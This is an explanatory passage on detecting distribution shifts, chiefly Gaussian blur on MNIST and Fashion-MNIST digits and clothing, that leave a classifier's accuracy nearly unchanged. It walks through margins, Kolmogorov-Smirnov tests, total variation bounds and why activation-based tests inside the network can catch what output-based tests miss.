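# Detecting distribution shifts that barely change a classifier's accuracy

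## Classifiers, distribution shift and statistical tests

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test the classifier and the data it receives in use. Such shifts often lower a classifier's accuracy, but some barely change it. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) blurred handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing and found that accuracy barely changed, while a statistical test on the activations inside the network still detected the blur reliably. They think such shifts still deserve attention because they may indicate a wrong assumption or a change in the conditions of use.

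### From image to predicted class

The classifiers in question are neural networks, that is, chains of simple functions known as layers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels enters as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies its incoming list x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies a fixed function φ to every entry:

output = φ(Wx + b)

A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The layer's outputs are called its activations, and the full list of activations for one image is the layer's representation of that image. Training adjusts W and b in every layer until the network's outputs on a set of labelled examples are close to the labels. For digits and clothing, Arnal and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers followed by four dense layers. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights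 across the image, while in a dense layer every output can depend on every input.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into the confidence vector by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so the vector's entries are positive and sum to one.

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the confidence vector is (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). The predicted class is the one with the largest entry. Lower the first logit to 3 and the vector becomes (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), which is a good deal less confident, with the same prediction. ("Confidence" is only a name here. Nothing in the formula guarantees that predictions at 0.844 are right 84 percent of the time.)

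Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest score. Measuring it requires labels, and the result is an estimate. The digit network of Arnal and colleagues reached 98.6 percent accuracy on 10,000 test images, making about 140 mistakes. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a study of where the standard digit images came from, gives the usual 95 percent interval for an error rate ν measured on n images as roughly ν ± 2√(ν(1 − ν)/n). For an error rate of 1 percent on 10,000 images, the margin is ± 0.2 percentage points, which corresponds to 100 ± 20 mistakes.

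Comparisons on the same images can detect much smaller differences in accuracy, because only the images on which the two results disagree matter. In Yadav and Bottou's calculation for two classifiers, four extra mistakes in 10,000 images can be enough to conclude that one classifier is worse, provided the other makes no mistakes that the first avoids. The same calculation works for one classifier tested on sharp and blurred copies of the same digits. Researchers can make that comparison in a laboratory, but someone running a classifier in the field usually has only the blurred image.

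### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled from 0 to 9. Pixel values run from 0 for the background to 255 for full ink. Its makers scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and then centred it in the larger frame.

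*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) replaces the digits with product photographs from the online shop Zalando, in the same format and with the same split. The ten classes are T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. The clothes are harder to classify than the digits. In Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, scored 97.3 percent on the digits and 89.7 percent on the clothes. The network of Arnal and colleagues dropped from 98.6 to 91.1 percent. Xiao and colleagues sharpened the photographs after shrinking them, so the clean images are crisper than shrinking alone would have left them, which matters when the shift is blur. Researchers still use both sets as first benchmarks, for instance for a quantum machine-learning architecture in *Machine learning development for quantum computing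 and neutrino physics* (2026).

### Gaussian blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, gives the formula for the weights, known as the kernel, in terms of the variance; with the width σ, the square root of the variance, it reads

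g(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

and the blurred image L is the convolution of the original image f with this kernel:

L(x, y) = ∬ g(ξ, η) f(x − ξ, y − η) dξ dη

The blurred value at each position is found by centring the kernel there, multiplying each nearby image value by the weight lying over it, and adding up the products. On a grid of pixels, the integral becomes a sum. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the blur spreads ink without adding any.

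The width σ, in pixels, sets how far the ink spreads. If a long vertical pen stroke, one pixel wide and with value 255, is blurred on an empty background with σ = 1, its own column has a value of about 102, the columns next to it about 62, and the next ones out about 14. A pixel's old value contributes about 62 percent of its new value at σ = 0.5, 16 percent at σ = 1 and 4 percent at σ = 2. Lindeberg shows that below about σ = 0.75, a kernel made by sampling the bell curve at the pixel centres spreads substantially less than its nominal width, so two programs with the same small σ may blur by different amounts.

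### What can change in the data

An example consists of an image x and its correct label y. Their joint probability factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the usual types of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

In a covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for a given image does not. For example, a slightly blurred 3 is still a 3. A less artificial example comes from the data used to build MNIST. The US standards agency NIST collected digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. The employees wrote far more cleanly, so a model trained on one set faced a shift when tested on the other. LeCun and colleagues removed this shift by mixing the two sources to create MNIST.

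A label shift changes how common each class is, but not how the images within a class look. If a digit classifier moves from reading postcodes to reading shop prices, nines will probably be more common but written the same way. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated this in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of methods for detecting shifts, by removing a fraction of the zeros from their test data.

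The correct label for a given input can also change, which engineers often call concept drift. For example, many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American reader could take for a 7, so a classifier moved between Europe and the United States may need to give the same image a different label.

Covariate shift and label shift both alter the mix of incoming images, so either can be detectable from unlabelled data. If only the correct labels change, the images and everything the network computes from them stay the same, so no method that works without labels, including a test on activations, can detect the shift.

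Blur fits the definition of covariate shift as long as the digit stays legible. Enough blur can make a 4 and a 9 look the same, and it is then unclear whether the sharp original's label is still correct for the blurred image.

### Two-sample tests

Any two random batches of images differ a little. A two-sample test is a rule for deciding when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. It starts from the null hypothesis that both batches come from the same distribution, H₀: P₀ = P₁. The tester reduces the difference between the batches to one number, the test statistic, and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below the significance level α, which the tester fixes beforehand, usually at 0.05. A monitor built on the test then raises an alarm. A p-value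 of 0.03 does not mean a 3 percent chance that nothing has changed, because that chance also depends on how common shifts are.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift, and a well-calibrated test keeps it at or below α. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift, and it depends on the size of the shift, the number of images and the quantity being compared. Arnal and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They draw one sample of clean images and one from a set containing altered images, run the test, repeat this 1,500 times and count the alarms. For the false-alarm rate, they draw both samples from the clean set. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, because one that always raises an alarm has a power of 1 but also a false-alarm rate of 1.

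When there is one number per image, say a single activation, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F₀(z) be the share of old values that are no larger than z, and F₁(z) the same share for the new values. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves (sup stands for supremum, which for finite samples is just the largest value):

T = sup |F₀(z) − F₁(z)|

Suppose the old values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and the new ones are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. Each sample's curve rises by one fifth at each of its values, so the gap between the curves can change only at these ten points.

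| z | F₀(z) | F₁(z) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

So T = 0.8. With samples this small, the p-value can be found by counting. If there is no shift, every way of dividing the ten ranked values into five old and five new is equally likely. Of the 252 ways, 20 give a gap of 0.8 or more, so p = 20/252, or about 0.079. At α = 0.05 the test does not detect a shift, even though the new values look clearly higher. It would do so only if the old and new values were completely separated, which gives T = 1 and p = 2/252, or about 0.008. With larger batches, much smaller gaps are significant. The threshold is a gap of about 0.19 with 100 values on each side,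 and about 0.06 with 1,000.

### Several tests at once

For a network with ten classes, black box shift detection (BBSD) compares the ten entries of each image's confidence vector between old and new data, and MAGDiff compares ten distances that it computes from activations. Both methods therefore run ten Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. If the tests were independent and each used α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

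The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level α by the number of tests, D. The detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/D, here 0.005. The chance that at least one of D events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most D × α/D = α. This holds however the tests depend on one another, and Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because they had no grounds for assuming anything about that dependence.

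Correcting for ten tests makes the detector miss some shifts it could have caught. The entries of a confidence vector must sum to one, so the tests overlap, and the true false-alarm rate can be well below 5 percent. With 100 images on each side, the correction raises the required gap from about 0.19 to about 0.24. With five on each side, no alarm is possible, because the smallest possible p-value, 0.008, is above the corrected threshold of 0.005. Each added feature makes the threshold stricter, so it must improve detection enough to make up for that. Arnal and colleagues got unimpressive results when they joined the confidence vector to the MAGDiff distances, which they attributed to the stricter threshold.

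### A shifted batch and a single odd input

These tests compare batches, so a single image has very little influence on them. In a batch of 100, swapping one image changes F₁ by at most 0.01 at any point, far less than the gap required for an alarm. A photograph of a cat among the digits will normally go undetected. Finding it is a job for anomaly detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, which scores each input separately. Rabanser and colleagues point out that shift detection becomes anomaly detection when the new data consist of one example, and that their own method cannot determine whether any particular image is out of place. With slight blur, by contrast, each digit could pass for an ordinary one, and the evidence of a change is in the batch as a whole.

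## Why accuracy can stay almost the same when the images change

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) treats accuracy as an average in which each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. This average doesn't measure how confident the network was or how far the correct class's score was above the others. Images and the activations they produce can therefore change a good deal without affecting accuracy. Accuracy changes only when images cross a decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of possible images where the two highest class scores are equal.

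### The margin

The margin measures how much room an image has before it crosses. It is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

m = z_y − max z_j (over all classes j other than y)

The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. In the earlier example, the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, so the margin is 2. If a shift lowers the first logit by 1.9, to 2.1, the classifier is still right. If the logit falls by another 0.2, to 1.9, the classifier wrongly picks the second class.

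If a shift moves no logit by more than δ, it moves the margin by at most 2δ, because the correct class can lose δ while its closest rival gains δ. Every image with a margin above 2δ keeps its right answer. (Some movements inside the network never reach the logits at all, namely those along the null space of the last layer.)

Suppose a shift lowers every margin by the same amount t. Accuracy then falls by the share of images whose margin was between 0 and t. Training usually keeps raising the correct class's score even after the classifier gets an image right, so in a good classifier most images end up with large margins. As t grows, accuracy should therefore hold steady until t reaches the range where most margins lie, then fall quickly.

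Images near a boundary tend to be ambiguous. In *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, Nouri (2026) trained a network on EMNIST Letters, which extends MNIST to the alphabet. The network made 908 mistakes on 20,800 test images, and 614 of them were within eight pairs of similar letters, including 344 between I and L. A shift that slightly reduces every margin will probably cause most of its new errors in pairs like these.

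Real shifts lower some margins more than others, and they raise some. For instance, blur might close an accidental gap in a pen stroke and so correct a mistake. Suppose a network classifies 9,860 of 10,000 digits correctly. After blurring, 60 of its right answers become wrong and 30 of its wrong answers become right.

| | Right after blur | Wrong after blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before blur | 9,800 | 60 | 9,860 |
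| Wrong before blur | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Total | 9,830 | 170 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls from 98.6 to 98.3 percent, a difference too small to notice without many labels. Yet all 10,000 images changed, and for 90 of them the network's prediction went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The network may also have switched from one wrong class to another on the 110 images it got wrong both times, which would not affect accuracy.

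Gains and losses can cancel almost completely. Nouri retrained the letter network with an objective that pushed the confusable pairs apart. The new network corrected 124 of the old one's mistakes but made 116 new ones, so accuracy rose by only 0.04 points even though 240 answers had switched between right and wrong. The same cancellation can happen when the images change instead of the network.

### The region of mistakes

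The argument can be put in terms of probability, which also gives a limit on how far accuracy can fall. Fix the classifier, and let M be the set of all pairs of image and label that it gets wrong. Let p₀ be the old distribution of such pairs and p₁ the new one. The error rate on the old data is the probability p₀(M), and on the new data it is p₁(M). Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so

accuracy₀ − accuracy₁ = p₁(M) − p₀(M)

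In the count example, M has a probability of 0.014 before the blur and 0.017 after it. Accuracy depends only on the probability of M, so a shift can rearrange the correctly classified examples in any way without changing accuracy, as long as they stay outside M.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one event A:

TV(p₀, p₁) = sup |p₁(A) − p₀(A)|

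M is one such event, so the change in accuracy can never exceed the total variation distance:

|accuracy₀ − accuracy₁| ≤ TV(p₀, p₁)

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that classify rows of tables, derives the accuracy gap in a slightly different form. It defines r as the ratio p₁/p₀, or how many times as common an example is in the new data as in the old. The gap is then the average, over the old data, of a quantity that equals r − 1 on mistakes and zero elsewhere. Unlike the plain subtraction above, this form assumes that every new example was possible under the old distribution, which blur can violate. The paper also gives the upper limit as twice the total variation distance, but the factor of two is unnecessary because the gap is a difference in the probability of a single event.

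Even the tighter limit can be much larger than the actual drop in accuracy. Suppose that 60 percent of the old digits are thin and correctly classified, 38.5 percent are thick and correctly classified, and 1.5 percent are misclassified. In the new data the shares are 10, 88 and 2 percent. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.5 + 0.495 + 0.005)/2 = 0.5. Accuracy could therefore have fallen by up to 50 points, but it fell by only half a point, because nearly all the change was among digits that the classifier gets right.

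### Different images, same answers

A small total variation (TV) distance between two image distributions guarantees a small change in accuracy, but accuracy can also stay almost the same when the distance is large, as can happen with blur. If an image is drawn from either distribution with equal chance, the best possible guess about which one it came from is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. When the distance is close to one, a single image is therefore almost always enough to tell the distributions apart.

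Sharp and blurred digits come close to this extreme. After a Gaussian blur with σ = 1, neighbouring pixels can differ by at most about 102 on the scale from 0 to 255. The difference is largest at a straight edge between empty background and full ink. Moving the kernel one pixel across that edge brings in one more column of ink, which contributes at most about 102, as in the example of the blurred pen stroke. A sharp digit typically goes from background to nearly full ink within one or two pixels, so at least one pair of neighbouring pixels there differs by more than 102. A program could therefore separate sharp digits from blurred ones almost without error by using only the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in each image, without identifying the digit.

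If the blur doesn't change the scores enough to overcome any image's margin, the classifier's answers stay the same and the accuracy gap is exactly zero, even though the total variation distance is close to one. The upper limit on the gap still holds, but it is useless because it allows accuracy to fall by almost any amount. Kumar and colleagues point out that total variation reaches its maximum whenever two distributions have no examples in common, however similar those examples are.

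Nguyen and colleagues found the same combination in real tabular data. On four of their datasets (hospital readmission, bank marketing, credit default and US census records), accuracy changed by 2.3 to 4.4 points, and for hospital readmission it improved. A standard detector based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two batches, still separated shifted from unshifted batches perfectly on all four. Several other detectors that are not designed to account for harm did the same on most of the datasets. Even CALD, which Nguyen and colleagues designed to raise alarms mainly for harmful shifts, responded to some of these shifts. They attribute the small changes in accuracy to the shifts mostly rearranging examples outside the region of mistakes. They call these shifts "benign" based on a cut-off of 4.84 points, and the bank marketing data, with a loss of 4.37 points,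 fall just below it.

A distance that takes account of how far each image has moved gives a more useful guarantee. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples must travel to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays small when a shift moves every image only slightly. Kumar and colleagues apply it to classifiers that add random noise to each input before classifying it. With Gaussian noise of width s and a Wasserstein distance of ε, accuracy changes by at most

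erf(ε / (2√2 · s))

where erf is the error function from statistics. If the images move by a tenth of the noise width on average, the limit is about 4 points, and if they move by the full noise width it is about 38. An ordinary network without added noise has no such protection. A similar guarantee would need a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and Kumar and colleagues note that for deep networks this limit is extremely large. Whether a light blur leaves the answers of an ordinary network alone is therefore something to measure, and it depends on what the blur removes.

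### What blur removes

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow variations across the whole frame to fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. The number of repetitions per pixel is the pattern's spatial frequency. Blur is a low-pass filter: it lets low frequencies through and weakens high ones. For a Gaussian blur of width σ, a pattern that repeats every λ pixels keeps the following share of its strength:

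exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

| Pattern repeats every | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | almost nothing |
| 4 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 20 pixels | 99% | 95% | 82% |

(At σ = 0.5, a sampled kernel removes less than the table indicates.)

An MNIST digit fills a box of 20 by 20 pixels. A 0 differs from a 1, and a trouser from a bag, mostly in the layout of ink or fabric over eight pixels or more, and a blur with σ = 1 leaves most of that layout in place. The blur mainly softens edges and removes fine texture, which handwriting hardly has. Some pairs differ instead in a small feature, such as the gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9. A shirt and a coat have much the same outline, so collars and buttons may matter more for telling them apart.

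Some indirect evidence suggests that coarse shape is enough for much of this task. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) describes networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with so much random noise that people could hardly recognise them. On clean test images, these networks reached about 80 to 90 percent accuracy on the digits and 70 to 80 percent on the clothes. They behaved roughly like a rule that picks the class whose average image is closest, and the average of thousands of handwritten digits is a blurry shape. The evidence is indirect because the networks were trained on noisy images rather than tested on blurred ones. Their accuracy on the digits was also far below that of a normally trained network, and the last ten percentage points or so may depend on finer detail.

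Two findings in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) fit this account. Small changes to an image's low frequencies affect a classifier's predictions more than small changes to its high frequencies, and deep networks strongly tend to become invariant to features that do not help separate the classes. The training data determine which features those are. A network trained on photographs may learn to rely on fur or bark textures, which blur removes.

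### Accuracy measured under blur

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) make the closest comparison between an easy and a harder dataset in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested both with the same range of Gaussian blurs. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger CIFAR-10 network under heavier blur in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. Mu and Gilmer (2019) built the standard collection of corrupted MNIST digits in *MNIST-C*.

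Two other studies measured accuracy at several levels of blur. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a network that recognises crop diseases from photographs. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five with the highest scores. This measure is more lenient than the accuracy used elsewhere in this report.

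| Images | Blur | Sharp | Blurred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian, σ = 1 | 97.4% | about 90% | Cavey and colleagues |
| MNIST | frosted glass | 99.2% | 94.0% | Mu and Gilmer |
| MNIST | motion | 99.2% | 93.7% | Mu and Gilmer |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, σ = 1 | 86.9% | 31% | Cavey and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, σ = 2 | about 93% | about 20% | Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues |
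| Crop diseases | Gaussian, level 4 of 5 | 99.6% | above 90% | *AgroVisNet* |
| Crop diseases | Gaussian, level 5 of 5 | 99.6% | 64.1% | *AgroVisNet* |
| ImageNet, top five | defocus, smallest radius | 92.9% | 90.4% | *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* |
| ImageNet, top five | defocus, largest radius | 92.9% | 66.1% | *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* |

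With a blur of σ = 1, Cavey and colleagues' MNIST network lost about 7 points of accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network lost about 56. A 7-point loss is too large to count as "almost the same", so the claim that blur hardly matters for MNIST holds only for lighter blurs or more robust networks than theirs. The MNIST-C figures probably overstate the usual effect of blur, because Mu and Gilmer chose a strength for each corruption that would cause mistakes. They considered Gaussian blur among their initial 31 corruptions but did not include it in the final benchmark of 15, and they give no accuracy for it.

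Few studies besides MAGDiff report accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under Gaussian blur. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) introduced a corrupted version of the dataset that includes blur, because its authors knew of no existing one.

Accuracy often falls slowly at first and then fast, as expected from the margin argument. The crop-disease network averaged about 97 percent over the first four levels of blur, then dropped to 64.1 percent at the fifth. On ImageNet the decline was smoother but still accelerated, with four successive increases in blur radius lowering accuracy by 2.5, 5.2, 8.1 and 10.9 points. On CIFAR-10 the steep drop comes before σ = 1. It doesn't start at the same blur width for all images, partly because σ is measured in pixels, and two pixels are a much larger part of a 32-pixel thumbnail than of a full-sized photograph. In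 *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about pictures scored 97 percent on 100 test items both with and without a blur of σ = 2, but a test that small could easily miss a true loss of two or three points.

Whether accuracy stays the same depends on the network as much as on the images. *Barnamala* (2026) compares two classifiers for handwritten Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. They score 99.75 and 99.71 percent on clean characters, but averaged over five levels of Gaussian blur, one scores 97.0 percent and the other 37.6. The paper's tentative explanation is that the weaker network's design amplifies the effects of blur. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) also found large differences between nine networks tested on Tamil characters with ten kinds of corruption. The most robust had a corruption error of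 0.75 relative to a common reference network, and the least robust 1.85. High accuracy on sharp characters is therefore not evidence that a network will stay accurate on blurred ones.

Blur lowers accuracy partly because the classifier hasn't been trained on blurred images, which often still contain enough information to identify the class. When Mu and Gilmer gave their digit network extra training on motion-blurred digits, its accuracy on such digits rose from 93.7 to 99.3 percent. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-10 by blurring just 10 to 20 percent of the training images, which raised accuracy at σ = 2 from about 20 percent to above 80. Nouri's letter network, also trained on altered images, lost only 0.25 points on average across ten kinds of corruption. An operator can therefore use training to make a shift harmless to accuracy, even though the blurred images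 still differ from the sharp ones as much as before.

### Small changes that reduce accuracy

How different an image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how accuracy will change. Moving an MNIST digit sideways or up and down leaves it legible, but it cut the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's network from 99.2 to 56.3 percent. The network had been trained only on centred digits. In the experiments of Cavey and colleagues, setting five random pixels to full brightness lowered the digit network's accuracy by roughly 45 points and the CIFAR-10 network's by about 6. Random noise also affected the digit network more. At a variance of 0.05, the digit network's accuracy fell to about 18 percent and the CIFAR-10 network's to about 63 percent, the reverse of the order under blur. Cavey and colleagues attribute the digit network's larger losses from bright pixels and noise to the empty background of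 MNIST, where any stray bright pixel stands out.

Unlike these changes, adversarial perturbations are usually hard to see. Modas defines one as the change to an image that most increases the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) while staying within a fixed size limit. Such a change can make the classifier predict any class the designer chooses, while the image looks the same to a person.

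A simplified calculation shows that the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose the margin depends linearly on the 784 pixels of a digit, with weights that all have the same size w but different signs. Change every pixel by a tiny amount ε. If the directions of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about √784 · wε = 28wε. If every change goes in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by 784wε, which is 28 times as much, even though both altered images differ from the original by the same amount. This ratio is greater for larger images. Blur is not designed to lower the margin, so it normally lowers it far less than a deliberate change of the same size.

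However, a subtle shift can lower accuracy even when nobody deliberately aims at the boundary. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used a generative model, a network that turns lists of random numbers into realistic pictures, to produce images resembling those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on images from one half of the space of random numbers and tested them on images from another half, tilted away from the first by an increasing angle. The two sets of images looked equivalent to Friedman and Chowers, but accuracy fell steadily as the angle increased. Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to make classifiers more robust, helped but still left a drop of around 10 percent. Doubling the number of training images made almost no difference. For many of the networks, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the distance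 between the test images and the training data.

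## Where the change remains visible inside the network

The final linear layer and the softmax remove part of the change that blur makes to the activations, so a test on earlier activations can detect shifts that a test on the outputs would miss.

### Movements that cancel in the last layer

The last layer takes the representation h from the layer before it (the penultimate layer) and computes the logits:

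z = Wh + b

If the representation moves by δ, the logits become W(h + δ) + b = z + Wδ. They stay the same whenever Wδ = 0, which means δ is in the null space of W.

A two-class classifier might represent each image with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and compute the logits h₁ + h₂ and −h₁ − h₂. A sharp image with h = (3, 1) gets the logits 4 and −4. If blur moves the representation to (1, 3), h₁ falls by 2 and h₂ rises by 2, so the logits don't change. If the representation of every image in a batch moved this way, a test on either h₁ or h₂ could detect the shift, but no test on the logits could, however many images it used.

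Real networks usually have far more activations than classes. With 1,024 activations and ten classes, W has ten rows, so the logits respond to at most ten independent directions and the null space has at least 1,014 dimensions. Any movement v splits into a part that changes the logits and a part that doesn't:

v_row = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

v_null = v − v_row

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. In the two-number example, the movement (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5), which changes the logits, and (0.5, −0.5), which doesn't.

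The null-space part of a representation has no effect on the predicted class, but it can help to show that an image is unusual. *ViM* (2022), a paper on detecting individual unusual images, calls the information in this part the "missing info in logits".

### Flattening by the softmax

With two classes, the confidence in the leading class depends only on the gap g between the logits: p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). If the gap grows from 0 to 4, confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.982. If it grows from 6 to 10, confidence rises only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. Most images have large gaps, so a shift can change the gaps considerably while barely changing average confidence.

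This flattening is reversible in principle, because log(p/(1 − p)) recovers the gap. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a gap above about 17 gives a confidence of exactly 1, so the gap can no longer be recovered. The softmax also permanently removes any constant added to all the logits. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same confidence vector as 14, 12 and 11.

The flattening affects some tests more than others. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the order of the values, so apart from rounding it gives the same result for p as for log(p/(1 − p)). Flattening therefore weakens BBSD with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests only slightly. It can weaken a detector much more if the detector compares average confidences or distances between confidence vectors.

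### Later layers cannot add evidence

The data processing inequality is the general rule behind these losses. If T is any fixed function, such as one layer of a network, then

TV(T(p₀), T(p₁)) ≤ TV(p₀, p₁)

where T(p₀) is the distribution of the function's outputs when its inputs come from p₀. The reason is that every event concerning the output, such as "the third activation is above 2", is also an event concerning the input. The left side is therefore the largest difference in probability over a smaller collection of events. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the rule for a broad family of measures of difference: transforming data can only reduce the ability to tell two distributions apart.

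In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) point out that the data processing inequality applies to a network layer by layer, because each layer computes its output from the previous one. The total variation distance between sharp and blurred digits is close to one at the pixels. From each layer to the next, it can stay the same or shrink, but it cannot grow.

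If the shift is known to be blur, this is a reason to test the pixels, for instance by measuring the largest difference between neighbouring pixels. Without that knowledge, the test has to catch any change in 784 pixels, which means covering far more possibilities.

### Why fewer dimensions can help

Suppose a monitor has 100 old and 100 new representations, in which the activations are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The shift raises the mean of one activation by 0.5, and the test statistic is the squared distance between the two average representations. The shift adds 0.25 to this statistic on average. With n images on each side and d activations, chance alone makes the statistic vary with a standard deviation of

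(2/n) · √(2d)

The standard deviation is 0.09 for 10 activations and 0.79 for 784. Because the irrelevant activations add noise, the same shift is nearly three standard deviations with 10 activations but only a third of one with 784.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that popular general-purpose tests lose power as dimensions are added. They argued that a fair comparison must hold the total difference between the distributions constant as the dimension rises. They measured this difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is closely tied to how hard two distributions are to tell apart. In one simulation, the means of two bell-shaped distributions differed by 1 in a single dimension, and the power of the maximum mean discrepancy test fell as the dimension rose, whatever kernel width they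 chose. Some earlier experiments had hidden the problem by moving the mean in every dimension, which made the task easier with each added dimension. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) found that combining several kernels slows the loss of power but doesn't prevent it.

Turgeman and Tirer proved a similar result for a classifier that assigns each example to the nearer of two estimated class means, where both classes have bell-shaped distributions. For any finite number of training examples, some reduction in dimension lowers the error rate, even though it adds no information. With class means two standard deviations apart and 50 training examples per class, their formula gives an error rate of about 37 percent in 784 dimensions and about 22 percent after a reduction to 64. A classifier that used the true means would have an error rate of 16 percent.

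Their reduction keeps the whole difference between the classes and discards only noise. A trained network also reduces dimension, but training selects features that separate the classes, which a shift may or may not change. A middle or late layer is a good place to test when it has removed much of the ordinary variation between images and kept enough of the shift, but we can't use the inequality to identify that layer in advance.

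*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) recommends monitoring gradients for the last layer only. These gradients measure how the model's fit would respond to small changes in that layer's parameters. Tracking fewer numbers lets the monitor estimate their normal variation more reliably. The paper also argues that the changes of interest in engineering often concern the relation between the representation and the output, which is the mapping the last layer computes.

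### A survival result without a size

Arnal and colleagues prove that a shift in a neural network's input usually changes the distribution of what the network computes. Their Corollary 1 concerns a continuous, non-constant function F computed by the network, and an input x with a given distribution. For a generic second input x′, the distribution of F(x′) differs from that of F(x). "Generic" means that the result holds for a dense open set of distributions of x′. Dense means that any distribution for which the result fails has others arbitrarily close to it for which it holds. Open means that if the result holds for a distribution, it still holds after any small enough change to that distribution.

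The proof shows how easily an exact match can be broken. Suppose two different input distributions produce the same distribution of some output. In one of them, some probability is moved from a group of inputs whose outputs are all above a value c to an input whose output is exactly c. This lowers the share of outputs above c, so the output distributions no longer match, however little probability is moved.

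The corollary gives no lower limit on the size of the remaining difference. It would hold even if only one image in a million produced a different output, which no batch of ordinary size would reveal. It also allows exceptions, such as a shift that moves every representation along the null space of the last layer. Because it covers the final output as well as the hidden layers, it can't explain why a test on a hidden layer would have more power than a test on the output. Arnal and colleagues say the corollary gives no true guarantee for their method and rely on experiments instead.

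### Comparing layers

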